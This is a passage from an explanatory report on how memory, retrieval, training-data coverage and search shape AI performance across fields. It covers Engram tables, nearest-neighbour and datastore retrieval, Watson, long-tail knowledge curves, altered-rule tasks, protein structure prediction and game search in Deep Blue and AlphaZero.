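A model can also have too much memory of this kind. In models of 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters, Cheng and colleagues varied the table's share of the spare capacity, meaning the parameters left idle on a given token. The models predicted text best when the table had 20 to 25 percent of this capacity. At about 60 percent, they did roughly as well as with no table at all. The researchers explain that a model with too few experts loses the ability to adapt its computation to the context, and they conclude that memory cannot replace computation under these conditions.

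A larger table is better when it does not take space from the experts. The researchers attached tables of about 258,000 to 10 million rows to a model of about 3 billion parameters. Each doubling reduced the prediction error by about the same amount, so the benefit is predictable, but the tenth million rows help much less than the first million.

Better prediction did not always improve task performance. Enlarging the table to 18.5 billion parameters raised most scores further, but it did not raise the MATH score and slightly lowered the scores on HumanEval and another programming test. Cheng and colleagues think the model with the larger table needed more training, because its lead in prediction was still growing when training stopped.

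### Why a lookup might help with reasoning

Cheng and colleagues argue that looking up phrases frees early layers for other work, as if the model had more layers. When they compared hidden states in the two 26.7-billion-parameter models, the states at layer 5 of the Engram model were most like those at about layer 12 of the model without a table. They also converted each layer's hidden state into a next-token prediction, and the Engram model got close to its final prediction in fewer layers than the other model did.

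The comparison of layers used hidden states from the ends of names of people, places and other entities, where a table of phrases should help most. It shows that the model recognises names in earlier layers, but not that it uses the layers this frees for reasoning.

Other evidence comes from long documents. When a table handles neighbouring words, attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another, can be used more for distant ones. Cheng and colleagues trained both models further on long texts, then tested how well they could find several pieces of information hidden in one. The Engram model scored 97.0 and the other model 84.2. The researchers had chosen versions of the two models that predicted text equally well before this extra training, so a general advantage in prediction cannot easily explain the gap.

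Van Opheusden and colleagues suggested something similar about board games, where better recognition may leave a player more time to look ahead. If the same is true of language models, memory can improve performance on problems whose answers it does not contain, and this gives some support to the broad outcome. But the benefit should be limited, because a table can free only the computation the model was using to recognise phrases.

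### Memory that helps with one task and harms another

Bi, Chen and colleagues found less consistent effects in *Memory Is Not Always Needed* (August 2026). They added Engram tables to two existing models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, through further training, then tested the models on laboratory procedures in biology and on molecules in chemistry. The scores below, where 1 is perfect, compare each original model with the version with only a table added.

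| Task | Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5 with table | Qwen3 | Qwen3 with table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a procedure | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Putting its steps in order | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Spotting errors in it | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Judging the structure of molecules | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Editing a molecule as instructed | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
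| Improving a molecule's properties | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

The results do not show a consistent difference between recall and reasoning. The table helped Qwen2.5 answer questions but not order steps, while the reverse was true for Qwen3. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, especially in editing molecules. Ordinary further training without a table improved editing much more than the table did, to 0.48 for Qwen2.5 and 0.56 for Qwen3. Combining that training with a table reduced Qwen3's score on questions about procedures from 0.60 to 0.39.

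Bi and colleagues also sorted questions by how the original model had struggled with them. In chemistry, memory raised scores by 4.7 points on a group of questions where the model's reasoning had been faulty, but lowered them by about 4 points where its answers had varied between attempts. In biology, scores on questions with varying answers rose by about 2 points. A retrieved association can apparently supply missing knowledge or distract a model from an answer it would have got right.

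Engram's gate is supposed to block unsuitable memories, but here it was not enough. Bi and colleagues therefore added rules that use features of each question to determine whether the memory is active, in which layers and how strongly. These rules did better than switching the memory on at random for the same share of questions. With them, Qwen3 scored 0.69 on the structure of molecules. But the researchers chose settings separately for each task and model, so this is a weak test of whether the method would work on a new task.

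The study is consistent with the earlier one. DeepSeek's model had its table from the start of training, so its other layers could learn to rely on it. The Qwen models had already learned to recognise common phrases in their early layers, so a table added later probably freed little computation. The mixed results, however, count against the idea that a developer can make a finished model better at science just by attaching more memory.

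### Retrieval from an external store

People can read, correct and add to an external store without retraining the model. An influential early design is the nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, which Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Generalization through Memorization*. They ran a trained model over a large collection of text and stored each token together with the model's hidden state just before it. When given a new text, the system finds the stored states closest to its current one, called the nearest neighbours, and looks up which tokens followed them.

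The neighbours provide a second prediction, in which closer neighbours count for more. The system mixes this with the model's own prediction:

p(next token) = λ × p_neighbours(next token) + (1 − λ) × p_model(next token)

The number λ sets how much weight the store receives. For example, suppose the model gives "Bleak" a probability of 0.1 after "Dickens wrote", and the neighbours give it 0.8. With λ at 0.25, the final probability is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275.

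Khandelwal and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.6, and one trained on about 3 billion tokens had a perplexity of 15.2. Giving the first model those 3 billion tokens as a store lowered its perplexity to 13.7, so looking the text up worked better than training on it. The store helped most with rare patterns, such as names and little-known facts.

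Retrieval compensated less well when the model had trained on a different kind of text. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.8 on books. Retrieving from a store of books reduced this to 20.5, but a model trained on books reached 11.9 without retrieval.

Better prediction of the next word also did little to improve reasoning. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) added nearest-neighbour stores to newer models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The stores helped somewhat with tasks such as telling whether a review was positive, but they mostly reduced scores on reasoning tasks. On school mathematics problems, one model's score fell from 14.8 to 12.1 percent with a store based partly on Wikipedia. A store of mathematics textbooks was less harmful but still did not help that model.

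Geng and colleagues then made the retrieved neighbours always include the correct answer. Scores on one set of questions about Wikipedia articles rose from 23.6 to only 46.4 out of 100. One question in another set asked for an actor who had starred in *Stargate SG-1* and made a guest appearance in *Twin Peaks*. The system retrieved actors from *Stargate SG-1* but did not combine this with the information about *Twin Peaks*. These small stores held at most 610 million tokens, and the method retrieves single tokens, so the results are a poor guide to systems that retrieve whole passages.

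### Larger stores and different kinds of question

Most later systems find relevant passages and place them in the model's context window with the question, so the model can reason about them. Shao, He and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, using a datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. On trivia, a 7-billion-parameter model with the datastore did better than a 13-billion-parameter model without it. On MMLU and medical exam questions, the datastore improved the smaller model's results, but they remained below the larger model's.

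The researchers suggested that their store lacked suitable textbooks and medical literature. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a more selective store, CompactDS. It had about 380 billion words, including textbooks and other educational material, and left out most ordinary web pages.

Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, combined public collections of web pages, scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and mathematical text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without each store.

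| Kind of question | Benchmark | Model | Without store | With store | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | SimpleQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 74.0 | Fang and colleagues |
| Trivia | TriviaQA | Llama 2 7B | 64.1 | 77.0 | Shao and colleagues |
| Medical exams | MedQA | Llama 2 7B | 36.6 | 39.4 | Shao and colleagues |
| Exams in 57 subjects | MMLU | Llama 2 7B | 45.8 | 49.3 | Shao and colleagues |
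| Harder exams | MMLU Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.8 | 53.1 | Lyu and colleagues |
| Harder exams | MMLU Pro | Llama 3.3 70B | 57.8 | 65.4 | Lyu and colleagues |
| Competition mathematics | MATH | Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 55.9 | Lyu and colleagues |
| Competition mathematics | MATH | Llama 3.3 70B | 72.3 | 77.0 | Lyu and colleagues |
| Graduate chemistry | GPQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 25.7 | 29.0 | Lyu and colleagues |
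| Graduate chemistry | GPQA | Llama 3.3 70B | 50.8 | 45.4 | Lyu and colleagues |

The largest gain by far is on SimpleQA, where most of the answers are in Wikipedia and the model only has to find and copy them. Gains on exams and mathematics are smaller but substantial, so retrieval can do more than supply isolated facts. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions written to be hard for non-experts to answer even with web access. Retrieval helped the smaller Llama model a little on the chemistry and physics questions, but made the larger one worse in all three of GPQA's subjects. But QwQ, a different model with 32 billion parameters, improved from 58.1 to 63.1 percent on a selection of the GPQA questions with the same store.

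The gains also depended on the kind of material in the store. When Lyu and colleagues used only mathematical texts, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on MATH rose from 46.9 to 52.7. Educational texts alone lowered the MATH score slightly but raised the MMLU Pro score more than any other single source. This partly fits the narrow outcome, since each field needed its own material. But one store can hold material for many fields, and the combined store improved both scores more than either source alone.

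Finding the right passage is much of the difficulty. For each multiple-choice question, Lyu and colleagues retrieved 100 passages and picked the three that most increased the probability the model gave to the correct answer. With these, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 71.2 percent on three exam benchmarks. Without retrieval, it averaged 55.0 percent and the 70-billion-parameter model averaged 70.1. The result with selected passages overstates what better retrieval could achieve, because the selection depended on knowing the answer and may have favoured passages that pushed the model towards it by chance. It still suggests the store contained much more useful information than the model normally got from it.

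### Retrieving what a model has already read

Fang and colleagues also trained their own models and let them retrieve from the same collections used in training. On MMLU, retrieval helped as much as multiplying training computation by almost five, on average, which suggests that the models had not learned everything useful from those collections during training. The multiplier was 7.2 for their second-smallest model and only 2.9 for the largest, which had 77.8 billion parameters. Retrieval still improved the largest model, but a smaller proportional increase in training computation would have produced the same improvement.

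The benefit extended beyond subjects that depend on memorising facts. It was equivalent to about six times the computation in science and mathematics, compared with 2.5 times in the humanities. Fang and colleagues suggest that models may learn scientific knowledge less easily during training, and that reading extra text may give the model more processing as well as more information.

Contamination could also produce such gains, because a store may contain the test questions. Fang and colleagues found about 14 percent of MMLU questions, and 32 percent of a set of 500 MATH problems, in common training data. When they removed the overlapping documents, the gain on MMLU hardly changed. The gain in mathematics shrank but was still considerable.

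In *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (April 2026), Singh, Yu and colleagues varied model size, amount of training and the size of the retrieval store in the same experiment. Their models were small, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters. A store with one token per parameter typically gave 91 percent of the largest benefit they observed. A model with a billion parameters would thus get most of the benefit from a billion tokens, and a store 20 times as large would add little.

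Shao and colleagues found that trivia scores were still rising when the store held more than a trillion tokens. The two findings are compatible if the benefit grows with the logarithm of the store's size, as it roughly did in the experiments of Singh and colleagues. A larger store would then always help, but each further gain of the same size would require multiplying the store by the same factor. Singh and colleagues used only general web text, so their result does not rule out larger benefits from adding better material.

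Stores of text that the models had already trained on helped 72 to 92 percent as much as stores of unfamiliar text, so most of the benefit did not come from new information. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding that models fail to use much of the information in their training text.

Whether larger models benefit more from retrieval depends on the measure. In the 2026 experiments, retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer most in small models with little training, but it improved accuracy on multiple-choice tests most in larger models with more training. A retrieved passage may make the right answer more likely without making it more likely than the wrong ones, and stronger models seem better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Shao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in older models. Even weak models answered more trivia questions correctly with a store, but the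 weakest still scored close to chance on MMLU.

A larger store can therefore improve a model in many fields at once, which broad superhuman ability requires, but how much it helps depends on how well the model can already use a relevant passage. Enlarging the store alone did not produce expert performance across fields in any of these experiments.

### Watson, from quiz questions to cancer care

IBM's Watson had superhuman recall but later struggled in a profession. In February 2011 it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson was an early combination of memory, retrieval and search, and it worked offline from about 200 million pages of stored text. Given a clue, it retrieved related passages, generated hundreds of possible answers and scored the evidence for each. It pressed the buzzer only when its confidence in the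 best answer was high enough.

IBM then adapted Watson to medicine. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York helped train a version that recommended cancer treatments. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a separate Watson project and put it on hold in 2016, before it was in regular use. In 2018 the health news outlet STAT reported that internal IBM documents described some of Watson's treatment recommendations as unsafe and incorrect. IBM sold much of its health-data business in 2022.

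IBM could load medical journals and textbooks much as it had loaded encyclopedias for *Jeopardy!*, but retrieval worked less well in the hospital. A *Jeopardy!* clue is a complete question in a sentence or two, while a patient's record may run to hundreds of pages of abbreviations and test results and still lack something important. The answer to a clue is also usually written down somewhere, whereas the best treatment for a particular patient with two other illnesses has to be worked out.

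Watson also lacked the kind of feedback on cancer treatment that had made it good at the quiz. For the quiz, IBM's engineers had used tens of thousands of old clues with known answers to adjust how much each kind of evidence should count. The cancer training relied heavily on invented patients and on the treatment preferences of doctors at one hospital, neither of which could show what treatments worked best.

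Watson is weak evidence about current AI, because it was a much older kind of system and its medical projects also had problems with management and hospital software. Its difficulty reading doctors' notes no longer matters much, because language models are far better at it. The lack of feedback remains a problem in cancer care, where doctors may wait years to see a treatment's results and usually cannot tell how the same patient would have done on a different one.

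## How performance depends on the amount of training data about a subject

Adding storage helps a model only if there is information to store, and people have written far more about some subjects than others. A model's training data may include thousands of documents about Florence but only two or three about a nearby village. To help judge whether AI becomes superhuman broadly or only in narrow tasks, researchers can measure how steeply performance falls from well-documented subjects to obscure ones, and whether it drops below that of specialists.

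### Counting the documents behind an answer

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how performance on simple factual questions depends on the amount of relevant training data. For example, for a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted the training documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. These counts are rough, because in a sample of 300 documents counted this way, 33 percent contained the full answer and another 27 percent contained something relevant.

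The researchers then asked models trivia questions that they had to answer from memory. The largest model, BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, got about 25 percent right when the training data contained about 10 documents relevant to a question, and more than 55 percent when it contained 10,000.

People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, and before the second run they deleted every document relevant to a selection of questions, about 30 percent of the text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and changed little on those with few, where the model had already done badly. The documents therefore explain much of the difference in accuracy between common and rare facts.

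In 2022, adding more text and building larger models both looked like poor ways to improve accuracy on rare facts. Separate collections of web text covered the same facts in similar proportions, so adding another would mostly repeat facts that were already common. The trend across BLOOM models implied that a model would need 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on rare facts, several million times as many as the largest BLOOM model had. (Elsewhere the paper gives 10¹⁵, which was also far out of reach.) Giving a model the relevant paragraph worked much better, and accuracy was then highest on the rarest facts.

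*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) found the same kind of curve for images. The researchers studied 10 models that match pictures with captions and 24 that generate pictures, and counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as "goldfish", appeared in the training data. Each tenfold increase in examples improved performance by about the same amount. When they took a collection of 200 million pictures and removed the 50 million most like the test pictures, the pattern persisted, so near copies of the test pictures cannot fully explain it.

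### What a tenfold increase buys

Researchers call this relationship log-linear, because accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of examples, *n*:

accuracy = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*n*)

Here *b* is the number of percentage points of accuracy that each tenfold increase in documents adds. For BLOOM it was about 10, since accuracy rose by about 30 points as the number of documents grew a thousandfold. At that rate, raising accuracy from 40 to 90 percent takes 50 / 10 = 5 tenfold increases, or 100,000 times as many documents. A subject with 1,000 documents would need 100 million, which is more than people will ever write about most subjects.

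On the same curve, a model scores only 20 points lower in a subject with a hundredth of the data. Whether this drop takes it below human level depends on how large its lead was. Suppose that specialists in every subject score 70 percent, and that a model scores 95 percent in the best-documented one. The model would score 75 percent in a subject with a hundredth of the data, still ahead of the specialists, and 65 percent in one with a thousandth. A log-linear curve is therefore compatible with either outcome. Neither study compared its models with specialists in the rare subjects, so neither shows how scarce the data must be before a model falls behind them.

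### Rare facts in newer models

Developers of most leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't count the documents about a subject. Researchers instead estimate frequency with substitutes such as Wikipedia page views. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article's text up to that fact and checking whether it could supply what came next. They tested recall by asking about the fact without that text and in both directions, such as where the band Oasis first performed and which band gave its first performance at that club.

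The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Pro, in percent. The last two rows count only facts that the model had stored.

| | Least-viewed fifth of pages | Most-viewed fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5 | 99.5 |
| Recalled without reasoning first | 63.3 | 84.6 |
| Recalled with reasoning | 83.4 | 95.9 |

The model had stored nearly all the rare facts but often couldn't recall them until it reasoned at length. This reasoning cut the gap from about 21 points to 12.5. In models built for reasoning, it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts that they had failed to recall directly, but at most 20 percent of the facts they had not stored. This suggests that the extra computation mostly helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

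Anything in Wikipedia is well documented compared with, say, the quirks of one factory's machinery. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) included more obscure subjects, with 1,400 questions ranging from common knowledge to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points, so going from 40 to 90 percent would take about 1,400 times the parameters. GPT-5.5 scored 83 percent overall, but the best models scored only 22 to 28 percent in the most obscure of seven groups. Li grouped the questions by which models could answer them, so some of that drop results from the grouping itself.

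Li's comparison over time is more informative. The number of parameters needed to match an older model on reasoning benchmarks has halved about every three and a half months. If recall of facts had improved at the same rate, models of a given size would have gained about 1.3 points a month on Li's questions. They gained about 0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li argues that better training can fit a procedure into fewer parameters, whereas a fact such as a founding date takes up the same space however good the training is. This is also an argument for storing facts in a lookup table that takes little compute, such as Engram.

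How well models store the kind of fact that Wikipedia records seems to depend less than it once did on the amount of training data about the subject. This dependence seems to have weakened less for recalling those facts, and hardly at all for more obscure ones. When training data covers a subject thinly, a model can also learn only some of the answers that sources give. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu et al., 2026) tested models on 1,094 questions on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August. The best model, Kimi K3, failed completely on 2.4 percent of them, but gave both documented answers on only 52.4 percent.

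A model may also treat an unknown name as familiar. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), three current models recognised nearly all the public figures they were asked about, including those whose pages get the fewest views. Two of them also claimed to know 14 to 20 percent of a set of invented people.

Looking up isolated facts largely makes up for a lack of training data about them. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), the best model scored 55.6 out of 100 from memory, while models with tools did almost perfectly. A missing skill is harder to supply, because a model may read a description of a method and still be unable to carry it out.

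### Familiar tasks with altered rules

A model that has learned a skill only in its usual form should do worse when the rules change slightly. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on the usual and altered versions of 11 tasks. Addition used base 9, in which 7 + 5 is written 13. A variant of the programming language Python numbered the items in a list from one instead of zero. Chess openings began with the knights and bishops swapped. The method stays the same in each case, so a model that had learned it in a general form should do about equally well on both versions.

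The models usually did better than chance on the altered versions but much worse than on the originals, with scores sometimes falling from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed simple checks that it had understood the new rule, so misreading the instructions explains little of its drop in performance. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for programs that draw objects upside down instead of upright, the share of programs that were valid code fell from 99 to 62 percent.

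The models also did better when the altered rule was more common. They did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Giving the models up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap between the usual and altered versions on addition problems but did not close it. Models that were better at the usual version of a task tended to be better at the altered one, which suggests that part of the skill carried over.

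People would also struggle with base 9 at first, though Wu and colleagues expect them to recover given time to think. Models from early 2023 reasoned much less before answering than current ones do, so their drop in performance may overstate the problem today.

Later evidence is limited. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that changing the rules lowered accuracy from 74.8 to 41.2 percent in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2 to 36.0 percent in a 3-billion-parameter one, but both models are small. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tests how well models trace the consequences of a changed premise. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, but without a score on the same kind of question with ordinary premises, we cannot tell how much the changed premises lowered its score.

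### Borrowing procedures from richer fields

A model could do well in a field with little data if methods from other fields apply there. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) looked for such methods by tracing two models' answers back to a sample of 5 million training documents. The models had 7 and 35 billion parameters, and each answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as calculating the slope of a line.

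Removing a document and retraining the model would measure that document's effect exactly, but nobody can afford to do this millions of times. The researchers instead estimated the effect with an influence function:

influence = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*

Here ∇*L* measures how the model's error on the document changes with each weight, which determines how training on the document moves the weights. *H*⁻¹ adjusts for how sharply the error over the whole training set curves in each direction, and ∇*f* measures how the log-probability of the answer changes with each weight. A positive result means the document made the answer more likely.

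For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents in 55 percent of cases for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger. For mathematical questions, it almost never did, even when the answer was somewhere in the sample. The influential documents for these questions tended to show how to solve that type of problem, in formulas or code. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others, and each document mattered less than it did for factual questions. This pattern is consistent with learning a method but not with looking up stored answers.

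The evidence covers only three types of easy problem that the models could already solve, and methods were shared only between problems of the same type. It doesn't show that practice in algebra helps with chemistry. However, code was influential for all three types, which hints at wider sharing. *Procedural Pretraining* gives more direct support for this. In its 2026 experiments, models that trained first on abstract procedures later learned better from ordinary data in several domains.

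An invented example shows how much a model could gain from steps it learned in other fields. Calculating a child's dose for a rare disease might take one fact from the small literature on that disease and three steps, such as adjusting for body weight, that are common throughout medicine. If the model had to learn all four parts from the small literature and had a 0.7 chance of getting each right, its chance of success would be 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. If it had learned the three steps elsewhere and had a 0.98 chance on each, its chance of success would be 0.7 × 0.98³, or about 0.66. Looking up the fact might raise the chance of getting that part right from 0.7 to 0.95, and the overall chance to about 0.89. The gain would be much smaller in a field whose important steps occur nowhere else.

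Obscure programming languages are a real example. According to *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), Python has between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many public code repositories as the languages in its test. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six AI agents simple problems in four of these languages and let them run their programs. One language, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, so even short tasks need long and fragile programs.

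GPT-5.4 solved 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. When Sharma and colleagues made it write Brainfuck directly, it solved 29. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 64 to 27 under the same restriction. In Python, an agent can name and reuse parts of a program, so it doesn't have to track every symbol itself. On one problem, Opus first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck that failed the tests, then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck that passed.

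Weaker agents did not manage this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the Brainfuck problems and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved four, even though all six agents scored between 73 and 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of ordinary software repairs. Written advice to generate the code with another program made almost no difference. Ready-made Python helper code raised Sonnet's total from 12 to 64 but Haiku's only from four to seven. An agent therefore needs considerable skill to take advantage of a field with more training data, and a benchmark in that field may not show whether the agent has that skill.

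These results are evidence against the view that AI will be superhuman only in fields with plentiful data of their own. They are weaker evidence against the view that it needs either plentiful data or quick checks, because the agents could run each program and immediately see whether it worked. A doctor treating a rare disease has no comparable check.

### Protein structure

AI far outperforms people at predicting the shapes of proteins, but its accuracy depends on how much data it has. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system, predicts that shape from the sequence of amino acids, and it gets much of its information from related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because when one changes, the other often has to change too for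 them to keep fitting together.

A protein with few known relatives provides little evidence of this kind. "Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold" (*Nature*, 2021) reports that accuracy falls substantially when there are fewer than about 30 related sequences, and that having more than about 100 adds little. Unlike the log-linear curves, this one flattens early, so most of the benefit comes from a modest number of relevant examples.

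Newer systems also predict how a protein fits together with a small molecule such as a drug. In *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models on "Runs N' Poses", a set of 2,600 such pairings published after the models' training data ended. Accuracy fell significantly as the pairings became less similar to the training data. IPT Online's *Co-Folding Models*, a trade-press article, reports a success rate of about 20 percent for the least familiar pairings. That figure is uncertain because one version of the test set, Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, has only 76 pairings in its least familiar group, compared with 477 in its most familiar.

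Škrinjar and colleagues conclude in their abstract, reproduced on the review site PREreview, that the models largely memorise how molecules sit in proteins. The models did somewhat better with molecules they had seen in many different proteins than with those seen in only one, so variety in the training data seems to help as well as quantity.

A later study, *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes*, found more favourable results. On 557 pairings absent from the training data, the AI models predicted the molecules' positions better than DOCK3.7, a conventional program. But all 557 involve the same protein, so they test new molecules more than new proteins. According to Walters, in *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*, a newer model called PEARL improved significantly when its developers supplied known structures relevant to the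 project, much as a language model improves when given the right passage.

Neither test compares the models with people. A chemist working without software might score below 20 percent on the unfamiliar pairings, so a steep fall in accuracy doesn't necessarily put a system below human level. The fall does make the system much less useful for discovering drugs, because the interesting molecules are often unfamiliar.

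### How a gap forms in a simple puzzle

Training data sometimes lacks examples of easy tasks. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The training data was a million randomly scrambled boards, each followed by the moves an algorithm used to solve it. The model then solved 2,998 of 3,000 new boards. The puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards, so the model had not simply memorised the solutions.

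But the model failed on a board one move from completion and on another that was already complete, where it should have stopped at once. It made a few unnecessary moves and then tried an impossible one. It had given its first wrong moves a probability of over 97 percent.

Bhatia's explanation is that random boards are almost never easy. Only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a set of a million would probably contain none. The model had still practised the final move about a million times, since every solution ends with one, but only after a long series of other moves. Calderon and colleagues similarly found that a model could often supply rare facts in their original context but not when asked directly.

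People who can solve hard boards can also solve easy ones, so a tester might not think to check whether a model can. Bhatia could count the puzzle's possible boards at each level of difficulty and see where the training data lacked them, and a developer could fill the gap by adding easy boards. Nobody can make such a count for a model trained on trillions of tokens about everything. Some of what is missing from its training data may be too obvious for anyone to have written down.

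## Search in games with exact rules

A program that plays a board game against itself can produce as much training data as its developers' computing power allows. Games therefore show what memory and search can achieve when training data are practically unlimited and the rules determine every result exactly.

### A small game tree

A game tree shows the positions that could follow from the current one. Suppose White has two possible moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. The table scores the four resulting positions from 0 (White loses) to 10 (White wins).

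| White's move | After Black's first reply | After Black's second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 2 |

Move B could lead to the best of the four positions, but only if Black makes a mistake. Black will choose the reply with the lower score, so A is worth 5 and B is worth 2, and White should play A. Programmers call this rule minimax. They also use alpha-beta pruning to save work. Once the program knows that A is worth 5 and B allows a reply worth 2, it can skip B's other reply, because B can't be worth more than 2.

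The search tree grows quickly with depth. A chess position has about 30 legal moves on average, so looking two moves ahead, one by each side, gives 900 positions, and looking six ahead gives 729 million. Programs can rarely follow every line to the end of the game, so they stop at some depth and use stored knowledge to estimate who is ahead.

### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that the machine's 480 specialised chips examined an average of 126 million positions a second in longer searches during the match. At that speed, trying every sequence of 12 moves would take more than 130 years. With pruning, Deep Blue could search to about that depth in three minutes, and it looked further along lines that forced the opponent's replies.

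Deep Blue also had a large memory. Its chips recognised about 8,000 patterns, such as a rook on an open file, and engineers set most of the patterns' values by hand. Grandmasters helped prepare an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and a database of 700,000 grandmaster games biased the program towards moves that strong players had chosen. Endgame tables covered every position with five or fewer pieces.

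Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4 to 2 in 1996. Before the rematch, its engineers more than doubled the number of chips, but they thought the search was already good enough and spent most of their time improving how the program evaluated positions. All that work was specific to chess. To build a Go program the same way, they would have had to start again with Go experts, and nobody had managed to write down good rules for evaluating a Go position.

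### How AlphaZero searches

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes in a position and produces two outputs. The first is a probability for each move, used as a first guess about what to play, and the second is a value between −1 and 1 that predicts the result of the game.

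The program then explores the game tree in a series of simulations. Each one starts from the present position and follows one move after another until it reaches a position that is new to the search. At each step, the program takes the move with the highest score, which in its standard form is

score = *Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move, and *P* is the network's probability for it. The number of simulations that have tried the move is *n*, and *N* is the total for all moves from the same position. The constant *c* controls how much the program explores. In this invented example, *c* is 1 and *N* is 100:

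| Move | *Q* | *P* | *n* | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 79 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 19 | 0.150 | 0.500 |
| C | −0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.133 |

In the next simulation, the program tries B because it has explored B much less than A, even though B's average is slightly worse. When the simulation reaches a new position, the program includes the network's value for that position in the average of every move on the path. After the last simulation, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

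Averaging suits a network that sometimes makes large errors, because those errors tend to cancel out. With minimax, a single badly overrated position can determine the choice of move.

### How the search trains the network

AlphaZero starts with random weights and plays both sides of each game, running 800 simulations per move. For every position, it records π, the share of simulations that went to each move. When the game ends, it also records the result, *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the weights, θ, to reduce

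loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *k*‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a predicted value, *v*, that differs from the actual result. The second penalises move probabilities, *p*, that differ from the shares the search produced, and the third keeps the weights small.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.1, but the search uses 60 percent of its simulations on that move. Training then moves the network's guess towards 0.6, which stores the result of the search in the network's memory. The next search starts from this better guess and so tends to produce better results, which are then used to train the network again.

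### One method and three separate players

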